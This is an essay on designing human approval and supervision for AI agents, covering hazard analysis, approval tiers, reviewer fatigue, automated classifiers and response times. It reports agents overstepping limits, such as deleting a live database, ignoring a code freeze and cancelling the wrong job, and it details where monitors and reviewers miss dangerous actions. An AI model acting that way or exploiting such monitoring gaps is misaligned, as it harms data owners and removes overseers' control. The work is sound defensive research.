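| How it is unsafe | An engineer stops the agent | The agent deletes old files |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent has stopped responding and nobody ends its session | The disk fills up and other teams' jobs crash |
| Wrong | The engineer stops it halfway through a sound database change | It deletes files that another team still uses |
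| Mistimed | The engineer stops it after a harmful change has spread | It deletes files before the backup has finished |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The engineer lifts a pause before finding the cause | It goes on deleting after the engineer has cancelled the task |

Carlucci and colleagues found no examples of the last kind for any of their seven control actions, perhaps because most of those actions are brief. This kind matters more for temporary access. An engineer who lets the agent write to a database for one repair and forgets to withdraw the permission has continued a reasonable action for too long.

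Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could happen. The person in charge may have good information and still decide badly, or the information may be late or false. A correct instruction may not get through, or may arrive but not have the intended effect. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios and grouped them into 35 types. In one type, the overseer rightly decides to stop the agent, but the company's procedure takes too long. In another, each overseer assumes somebody else is watching.

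For the deleted files, the requirement might be that the agent may not delete anything it did not create until the owner confirms it is no longer needed. STPA does not determine whether a person has to enforce this. The developer could withhold the power to delete, make the agent archive files instead, or have software check each file against a list of owners. A person is the right choice when software cannot reliably settle the question, such as whether a vague request covered these files, and there is time to ask. Where a fixed rule gives the right answer, an approval step mostly adds delay.

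### Decisions that no agent action triggers

Some decisions need a person even though the agent never asks for them. Carlucci and colleagues combined published safety frameworks, company reports and laws into one description of how a frontier developer governs internal use, then looked for control actions assigned to nobody. In the public record, they found an executive who can authorise temporary internal deployment before a full audit is complete, but nobody with the matching authority to pause or restrict a model. They also found a description of the software that enforces access rules, but not of who writes those rules or notices when they have become too loose. Developers may well have people doing these jobs, but an institute cannot tell from the documents, so it should ask developers to name them.

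Their third method looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work when nothing has failed. Over several months, exceptions to the access rules pile up, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more changes to check in the same hours. Each adjustment is sensible, but together they loosen every safeguard. Replacing the model without changing the monitoring creates a similar gap overnight. A protocol should therefore require someone to decide whether a new model inherits the agent's permissions, and someone to review the accumulated exceptions on a fixed date.

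These findings are possibilities to investigate, not evidence of what happens inside any company. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, did not rank the hazards by likelihood, and expect that other analysts would draw the diagram differently. The method behind the drift findings also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards.

### Starting from access, or from mistakes

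Stix and colleagues offer a quicker way to start, which needs no diagram. They examine the deployment context (the setting and the job), the affordances (the resources and opportunities the system has to affect the world) and the permissions (what it may do with them). An agent's connection to a social media site is an affordance, and being allowed to post there is a permission. The job matters as much as the setting. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a much smaller risk than one that helps select targets. Stix and colleagues would reject some deployments whatever the safeguards, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

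Their worked example is an assistant that manages someone's email. They remove its internet access, which it does not need for replying to messages, and let it archive emails but not delete them. It can see when the user is busy but not what the appointments are. None of these three restrictions needs an approval step. To stop the assistant leaking files, they suggest limiting its access to one folder or having the user approve each message before it goes out.

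The maintenance agent works in a high-stakes setting because its cluster trains the company's next models. Applying the same questions would probably mean removing its general internet access, its power to delete backups and its access to model weights. But every restriction also makes the agent less useful. Stix and colleagues expect growing pressure to loosen the limits, and they warn that more capable systems may persuade people to grant them more access. Their checklist covers how one failure could spread to other systems, but it is less helpful than STPA for problems with timing or an overseer who has wrong information.

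*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using a model's mistakes in testing to decide what access to remove. The organisation deploying the model tests it on questions that resemble its real job, then lists the access the model would need to act on its wrong answers. The organisation withdraws any access that the wrong answers require but the right answer does not.

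In one example, an analyst cleared only for secret material asks a model to summarise 11 pages of notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. The model answers wrongly if it marks those lines itself or includes them unmarked in the summary. The right answer is to leave them out of the summary and propose markings for a human classifier to confirm. The organisation can therefore remove two of the model's ten permissions, editing the notes and summarising unmarked lines, and the model can still give the right answer.

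Pistillo and colleagues illustrate the method with this one invented question and do not report trying it on a model. They accept that benchmarks can be unrealistic or incomplete, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Removing permissions cannot make the model tell the analyst that lines are missing, so this disclosure would need a separate requirement.

For the maintenance agent, a log of real incidents may work better than a benchmark. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent should have asked which job the user meant, and asking does not require the power to cancel other people's jobs.

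The three methods work best together. Cutting unnecessary access takes little effort and leaves fewer actions to analyse. Analysts can then apply STPA to the remaining actions, and real mistakes show what they did not foresee.

### Five questions for sorting actions

The remaining actions need sorting by how much human attention each deserves. Five questions cover most of what matters.

Whether an action needs a person depends partly on whether someone can undo it in practice. A deleted file is recoverable only if a backup exists and somebody has checked that it works. Some actions, such as signing a contract, create obligations that continue afterwards.

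Whether an action needs a person depends partly on whether its effects reach outside the organisation. The developer can repair its own cluster, but it cannot recall data that has gone to another company.

One consideration in deciding whether an action needs a person is whether it gives the agent privilege, meaning access or authority it did not have before. Reversibility can be a misleading guide to these actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised in May 2026, now describes how the automation company Dayos sorts its IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review them. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and lets its agent handle them. That may be reasonable in an ordinary office, but withdrawing someone's access to a training cluster does not take back what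 they have already copied.

Checking afterwards prevents harm only if someone can notice the problem, decide what to do and intervene before the action does its damage. Where developers give a figure, Carlucci and colleagues put the delay before a person reviews a flagged session at about 30 minutes. That would be too slow for a case like PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds.

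Actions that affect oversight itself, such as changes to logs, monitors, access rules or safety tests, deserve the most suspicion, because a mistake there can hide all the others.

Letting the worst of these answers set the minimum level of control is safer than adding them into a single score. For example, a change that switched off part of the agent's monitoring could be slow, internal and easy to reverse, and so get a low total.

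### Too many approvals, or approvals in the wrong place

Requiring a person to approve every action can make reviewers less attentive and take up much of their day. In its manual mode, Claude Code can read files freely but asks before it edits them or runs commands that could change the system, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users accept 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention. If the maintenance agent took 400 actions a day and each needed a minute's thought, one reviewer would spend almost seven hours on them.

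Dayos avoids this by sending only about 30% of its requests to an engineer for approval. Its agent resolves another 60% with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample of those every two weeks. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Anthropic's auto mode instead uses a second model to screen the riskier actions. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The second sample is small, but a miss rate near 17% is too high for the most harmful actions. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A classifier like this could reduce the number of moderate-risk actions that a person has to review.

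The opposite error is to check each action separately when the harm comes from the sequence. Suppose the maintenance agent saves disk space by keeping the cluster's logs for less time. A week later it exempts a slow program from a security test, then gives that program access to a second database. Reviewers could reasonably approve all three changes, especially if a different person saw each one. Together, the changes leave a program with wider access, less testing and a shorter record of what it did. Carlucci and colleagues identify this gap in published safeguards, where reviewers judge individual code changes and nobody is assigned to judge their combined effect.

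Part of the remedy is to approve actions in larger units. Auto mode treats a chain of linked commands as one action and also checks the tasks an agent hands to other agents. For the maintenance agent, a person could approve the plan for a whole repair, and the agent would have to ask again before departing from it. Limits on running totals also help, such as files deleted in a day or exceptions in force. Anthropic applies such a limit to refusals. After three in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to look.

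Slow sequences of changes need a different check. Someone who did not approve the individual changes could compare the agent's current access and safeguards with the original ones, perhaps once a month. Exceptions should expire unless a person renews them. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) could help reviewers decide which combinations to look for, because it traces paths from an agent's actions to loss of control. But it assumes a capable system secretly pursuing its own goals and covers only paths that the AI carries out without human help, so it would not cover a path in which a well-meaning engineer approves each step.

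### The maintenance agent's actions, sorted

In the table below, "automatic" means the agent acts and the system keeps an ordinary record. "Logged" means a named person also checks the action afterwards.

| Action | Level | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, error logs and job status, but not passwords or keys | Automatic | Changes nothing |
| Edit files and run tests on its own branch, inside a sandbox | Automatic | Easy to undo, and affects nobody else |
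| Install a library already on the project's approved list | Logged | A person has already approved the library, but a new version may bring faults |
| Disconnect a machine that shows signs of a break-in | Logged, with an immediate alert | Delay may do more harm than a false alarm |
| Merge a change into the shared code | One approver | Others will build on it |
| Cancel a job or delete a branch that it did not create | One approver, the owner | Only the owner knows whether it still matters |
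| Put a new version of an internal service into use | One approver | Affects many people, but a tested rollback exists |
| Change the structure of a live database | Two approvers | Fast, and may be impossible to undo |
| Send code or data outside the company | Two approvers | Nobody can recall it |
| Use a credential it found, or widen its own access | Forbidden | Gains privilege that nobody gave it |
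| Change the logs, monitors or safety tests that apply to it | Forbidden | Weakens oversight |

Anything not on the list should wait for a person's approval, in line with IMDA's advice to refuse by default when no approval policy exists. The cluster's access controls also have to enforce the list, because a list that exists only in the agent's instructions can fail, as the freeze meant to protect Lemkin's database did.

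It can be safer to let the agent disconnect a machine without asking, because an intruder may copy data within minutes and reconnecting the machine is usually easy. Waiting for approval can make a necessary action come too late or not at all, which is one of the unsafe actions in STPA. The permission should have a daily limit and exclude machines that run monitoring or backups, since disconnecting those would reduce oversight.

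Dayos would not let its agent put new software into use or change security settings at all. The table is more permissive about new software, on the assumption that engineers have rehearsed returning to the old version. If they haven't, putting new software into use belongs with the database changes. Two approvers are justified for changes to a live database because these changes are rare and one person can easily mistake the live database for a test copy. But the second approver adds little if they approve because the first one did.

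Merging code is the hardest action to classify, because it is frequent and its effects vary widely. Requiring one approver per merge is a compromise between overwhelming reviewers and letting the agent's mistakes into everyone's work, with a second approver for changes to access controls or to the software that trains models. The agent has to edit ordinary tests, since a repair often changes what a program should do. It should not edit the tests that protect security or measure its own behaviour, so those need to be kept separately, where it cannot write.

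Before the agent cancels someone's job, the owner has to give approval that names that job. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted a loosely related remark as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change and does not clearly permit overwriting its history.

The two prohibitions will sometimes slow down legitimate work. An agent might find a credential that would let it fix an urgent fault, or a broken monitor might need repair. Exceptions approved by two people would cover these cases, but they would also give the agent a permanent way to get more access and a reason to argue for it. It is better for the agent to report the problem and, if useful, draft the repair. An engineer can then make the change under their own name, using access that the agent never receives.

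## Designing the approval step so that a reviewer can refuse

A developer decides which of an agent's actions need approval, and a reviewer then allows or refuses each request. Much of the recent evidence on reviewers comes from users of coding agents, who hardly ever refuse. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic reported the figure in March 2026, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

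An approval rate does not show how people handle dangerous requests. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they review more of them.

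Auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer guarding a live database would probably do better than 13.6%, but might still do poorly.

People also miss problems when they have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or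 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

Security prompts can work better than this. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates. They continued past up to 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, according to Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*, and the researchers took the gap between the two browsers as a sign that a warning's design matters a great deal. A browser shows these warnings only when it has found some evidence of a problem, whereas a coding agent may ask about every command of a certain type. This difference is a reason to keep approval requests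 rare and specific.

### What the reviewer sees, and who writes it

A reviewer often has little information besides the request. If the agent writes the request, the reviewer may mistake the agent's errors for facts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people use Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent. One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Participants also asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

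The researchers then showed 12 people tasks that the agent had finished, each with one of three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows mostly process.

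A third study, also with 12 people, tested a more polished interface built around the requirements list. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A better layout also can't correct false information. In the second study, the researchers wrote the summaries by hand from the agent's own record, and they ticked off any requirement the record listed as complete, even when it was not. An AI model summarising the same record could easily repeat these errors.

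Anthropic designed its automated reviewer to avoid this problem. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also does not see the output of the agent's tools. In tests, adding both made it worse at catching agents that had overstepped. Without this information, however, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

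People are not classifiers, but explanations can mislead them too. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had no connection to how the algorithm worked. It seems safer for separate software to supply the facts and for the agent's reasons to come last. If the maintenance agent from the developer's cluster asks to delete 214 old files, the request might look like this:

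| What the reviewer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The exact command and the full list of files | The access-control software holding the action |
| Who owns the files and when anyone last used them | The file system's records |
| Whether a backup exists, and the date of the last successful restore | The backup system |
| The engineer's original instruction, word for word | The task record |
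| Anything the software could not establish, such as a missing owner | The access-control software, at the top of the page |
| Why the agent wants to delete the files | The agent, under a label that says so |

Some evidence suggests that concrete material helps reviewers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, less often approved four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. These are developers' own reports, and careful developers may both inspect diffs and review actions closely without one causing the other.

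The reviewer also needs more choices than yes and no. Several Magentic-UI users wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. For the 214 files, a reviewer might allow the agent to archive them, or approve only those whose owner has agreed. People refuse more often when they have something they can judge. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but they show that the same users don't approve everything automatically.

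### How many requests one person handles

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents, each taking 200 actions a day, and 1% of those actions need approval. That makes 2,000 requests a day. If each request takes three minutes to review, the developer needs 100 reviewer-hours a day, or 20 people if each can do five hours of careful review.

| Situation | Requests a day | Reviewer-hours | Time per decision |
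|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2,000 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| Half the staff | 2,000 | 50 | 90 seconds |
| Twice the share of actions needing approval | 4,000 | 100 | 90 seconds |
| Both changes | 4,000 | 50 | 45 seconds |

All four situations may look the same from the outside, because every request still gets an answer on the same day. The third is the easiest to overlook. If an institute responds to an incident by adding actions to the approval list, reviewers may give all the other actions half as much attention.

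Three minutes per request is an assumption, and it may be too short for difficult requests. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. These times include fixing any defect found, so the extra five minutes were not all spent on inspection. Still, if each request took 10.8 minutes, 2,000 requests would take 360 reviewer-hours, and the team could handle only about 555 requests in 100 hours.

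A developer with too few reviewers can hire more, cut unnecessary requests, or run fewer agents. An institute could set a minimum average time per decision and require the developer to pause agents when the queue is too long for reviewers to meet it. Otherwise, reviewers will probably keep up by reading less of each request.

The number of requests per person matters as well as the time for each. The 20 reviewers in the original plan would each handle 100 a day, but Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50. Those testers were coding between prompts, so the result may not apply to full-time reviewers. Still, it is a reason to try 40 people with 50 requests each. They would spend two and a half hours a day on review and the rest on other work, and the total review hours would stay the same.

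Reviewers also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Dangerous requests are likely to be much rarer than that. If they made up one in 1,000, each of the 20 reviewers would see one every ten working days on average.

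Practice with feedback can reduce the effect. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images were for practice and came with the correct answer, and 20% of the remaining images were cancerous. When half the practice images were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

An approval queue could do something similar with seeded tests, which are planted requests that look unsafe but are harmless. To match the experiment's proportions, the developer would have to add 1,000 seeded tests to the 2,000 real requests, which would take 50 more reviewer-hours a day. A short drill at the start of each shift would take less time, but the benefit may not last. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11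 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty. A few seeded tests spread through the day are probably a better use of the time than a drill at the start of the shift.

### Whether silence means refusal

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action should not go ahead. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ends a run when its classifier has blocked too many actions and no one is available to ask. Ending the whole run is not always necessary, because an agent can often continue with other work while a request waits. If the request expires, the agent has to submit it again with up-to-date facts, because an approval based on yesterday's backup may no longer be safe.

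Treating silence as refusal is risky when inaction is dangerous. The usual remedy would be to have a second reviewer on call. For the few actions that cannot wait for a second reviewer, such as disconnecting a machine during a break-in, the developer can give the agent limited permission in advance. Automatically approving requests after ten minutes is worse than either option, because requests would then get the least review during the busiest periods.

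The agent also has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". This can happen by accident if the agent sends an email and then asks someone to approve the completed task.

Standing approvals also let actions go ahead without anyone reviewing them. Anthropic found that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because an agent can write a program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

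In a high-stakes setting, an approval should cover one action on one named target and then expire. Standing permission works better on a phone, where it covers a fixed resource such as the camera. A coding agent chooses its commands as the task unfolds, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, so a reviewer who approves one command learns little about the next. If reviewers keep receiving the same harmless request, they can ask whoever maintains the list of actions that need approval to take that action off it, instead of writing a private exception.

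A refusal also has to hold when the agent resubmits the request. Suppose reviewers refuse a certain dangerous request half the time, and the agent can submit it to a different person after each refusal. The chance that someone approves it within three attempts is 87.5%. A repeated request should therefore show the earlier refusal and go back to the same reviewer or to someone more senior.

### One approver or two

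A second approver helps only if they catch dangerous requests that the first one misses. If each approver misses half of these requests, the two together miss a quarter when their misses are unrelated, but still half when they miss the same ones. Two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about 75% of dangerous commands even if their misses were unrelated.

The misses are probably related. In the cell-sorting experiment, Epping and colleagues combined seven people's answers by majority vote. This usually reduced errors, but when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the group missed more of them than the average individual did. If each person recognises a cancerous cell with probability *p*, and their judgements are independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half, so voting slightly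 increases misses when each person misses cancerous cells more often than not.

An approval step can avoid this by letting either person refuse. A second reviewer then cannot increase the number of misses unless each person becomes less careful because the other is there. However, more harmless actions will be refused. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, two independent reviewers will together refuse almost 10%. Requiring a second approver for every request would also double the 100 reviewer-hours, while requiring one for just the riskiest tenth would add ten hours.

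Even a person and a machine can miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Some commands were presumably hard for both to recognize as dangerous. This is a reason to choose approvers with different knowledge, such as one who knows the database and one who knows the company's security.

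The second approver should probably not see the first one's answer before deciding. The reason is mostly an analogy with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Green cites police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. A colleague's approval is also a recommendation, and a respected colleague's may be harder to question than a machine's. Hiding the first answer takes almost no effort. If the two approvers disagree, the action stays blocked while they discuss it.

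It may also help to ask reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no. When Epping and colleagues did this on the labelling platform and corrected for people's tendency to guess too low, groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for groups that answered yes or no. False alarms rose, but only to around 3%. The correction requires cases with known answers, which seeded tests could provide. Nobody has shown that this method works as well for requests to change a database, where each case is different and one wrong approval can cause serious harm.

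### Who reviews, and what happens when they refuse

Skill in the subject seems to matter more than experience with AI. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. It therefore makes sense to choose someone who knows databases to review a database change, rather than someone who uses agents all day. Even the advanced programmers, however, missed more than four defects in ten.

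People who know about the risks do not necessarily review actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more casually. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

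Careful code reviewers may also approve an agent's actions without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. A company that appoints its best code reviewers to the approval queue should check that they review actions as carefully as code.

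These results raise doubts about the EU AI Act's reliance on making overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects two of the causes, the system's design and the context in which people use it. Green also cites research showing that the bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Training may still help reviewers recognize a dangerous request, but it can't replace giving them enough time and a request they can evaluate.

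There is much less evidence on independence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. The engineer who started an agent's task knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but also wants the task finished. For high-stakes actions, the two approvers could be that engineer and someone whose manager has no stake in the deadline.

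People refuse more readily when refusing has few consequences for them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied manipulative web pages, such as those that steer users into agreeing to things they don't want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people doing the task themselves, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Supervision may have worked partly because participants in an experiment can abandon a task without upsetting anyone. Even so, some supervisors narrowed their attention and missed actions that went by too fast.

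Refusing a request may delay a release or annoy a colleague, but a protocol can make it easier. Reviewers should be able to refuse with a short reason, including "I don't understand this", without having to prove that the action is dangerous. Managers should not judge reviewers by how many requests they approve. Anyone who overrules a refusal should have to be more senior than the reviewer, give a reason in writing and take responsibility for the result. An institute can then check how often managers overrule refusals, and whether reviewers who refuse a lot are soon moved to other jobs.

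### Which requests an automated reviewer may settle

Automated approval can leave people with fewer requests to review and more time for each, but it has its own trade-off between misses and false alarms. Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast filter that makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. In tests, the filter missed 6.6% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

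A developer could instead send everything the first stage flags to people. If 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, a false alarm rate of 8.5% would produce about 17,000 unnecessary requests a day, which would take reviewers 850 hours at three minutes each. Even a developer that would rather rely on people would therefore find some automated judgement hard to avoid.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the kind of request. It was 11% for the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Apollo Research tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past the classifier, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in an outside test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. This was partly because edits to files inside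 a project skip the classifier. A person's judgement seems most valuable for ambiguous requests, although no comparison shows how well people would have done on the same scenarios.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model also graded the sessions.

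Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should be allowed to share in various situations. Their system then predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. This approach suits matters of preference, such as whether an airline should get someone's date of birth, but it is less suited to safety, because a system that learns from people who approve 97% of requests will learn to approve nearly everything.

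An automated reviewer can reasonably decide requests that are easy to undo, affect only the developer's own systems and match a specific instruction. It can also refuse any request. Ambiguous requests should go to a person, and an automated approval should not replace either of the two approvers for the most serious actions. Someone also needs to check a sample of the automated reviewer's approvals, because otherwise no one will see its mistakes.

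In the staffing example, suppose two of the 2,000 daily requests are dangerous, and software decides 1,800 and passes 200 to people. If the software misses 11% of dangerous requests, about one in 110 of the requests reviewers see would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. Reviewers could spend 10.8 minutes on each request, for a total of 36 reviewer-hours a day. About one dangerous action every five days would go ahead without a person seeing it. At Machine Heart's 81% miss rate, it would be more than one a day, so this design depends on keeping ambiguous requests away from the software.

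### The objection that review shifts the blame

Some critics think that requiring human review can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that a person have discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. Officials can then adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is supposedly checking it, and when it causes harm, the blame falls on that person instead of on whoever chose the algorithm.

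Green cites a case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required warnings about the tool's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. But in several American jurisdictions, judges who overrode such tools often did so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

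The objection applies easily to AI agents. If a developer halves its review team and a reviewer with 90 seconds to decide approves the deletion of a live database, the log shows the reviewer's name but not that of the executive who cut the team. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

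Green's evidence is inconclusive for agents because much of it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check at the time of the decision. A reviewer of an agent's action can often check the relevant facts, such as whether a backup exists or who owns a file. Green also mentions an exception, a child welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. However, Anthropic's testers only had to recognise a clearly dangerous command, and most did not.

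The reply to Green is that institutions can create the conditions for effective review. Gaube and colleagues recommend that organisations explicitly assign the role of reviewer, train people for it, and give them enough time and the power to intervene. They also recommend several layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs, others look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. They judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework came from a seminar of researchers from several disciplines, and they present it as a starting point, not a proven method.

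Green also proposes an institutional remedy, under which an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. An agency that lacked this evidence could not use the algorithm just by promising to supervise it.

Additional procedures can fail in the same way as the approval step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even regular inspections can become "oversight theatre" that satisfies regulators and changes nothing. This makes the burden of proof the most useful part of Green's proposal. A safety institute could refuse to count an approval step as a safeguard until the developer has shown that its own reviewers catch dangerous requests under normal workloads. If they can't, the developer would have to prevent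 the agent from taking the action or accept that the action has no safeguard.

The institute can also require the executive who sets the size of the review team and the number of agents to accept responsibility in writing for the resulting workload. Each approval record should show how many requests the reviewer had handled that day and how long they had for this one, so that an investigator who finds a 45-second approval can tell who was responsible for the short review time.

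## Supervising agents that act faster than people can approve

An approval step covers only a small part of what agents do. In the example of a developer whose 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, 2,000 actions wait for approval and the other 198,000 go ahead without it. If one of those 198,000 is dangerous, people can limit the damage only by acting as humans on the loop, who notice the problem and intervene.

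Sometimes people have no time to intervene, as with the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. But serious harm often takes many steps, and in two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents were active for days before anyone stopped them. In one, the people in charge had no early alert, and in the other, staff saw several warning signs but the tests continued.

### From a record to an action

Supervision depends on a chain of steps. Software records what the agents do. A monitor, usually another piece of software, checks the record and raises an alert if something looks wrong. A person reads the alert and works out what it means. If that person can't stop the agents, they escalate the alert to someone who can. Someone then pauses the agents, cuts off their access, or lets them continue.

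Detection time runs from the first unwanted action to the alert. Escalation time runs from the alert until somebody with authority understands the problem well enough to decide. Response time runs from then until the intervention takes effect. Supervision prevents a harm only if

detection time + escalation time + response time < time to harm,

where the time to harm is how long the agents need to get from the first unwanted action to damage that nobody can undo. An engineer who answers every alert within five minutes achieves little if the alert comes a week late.

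Faster agents can cause harm sooner, and they do more during any delay. If people take an hour to decide what to do, 1,000 agents that each act once a minute will take 60,000 actions in that time.

The number of agents affects every step. Reading a day's 200,000 actions at ten seconds each would take about 555 hours, so software has to do most of the reading. Detection then depends on what the software's designers thought to look for. Stopping 1,000 agents one by one, at a minute each, would take almost 17 hours, so responders need a command that stops many at once.

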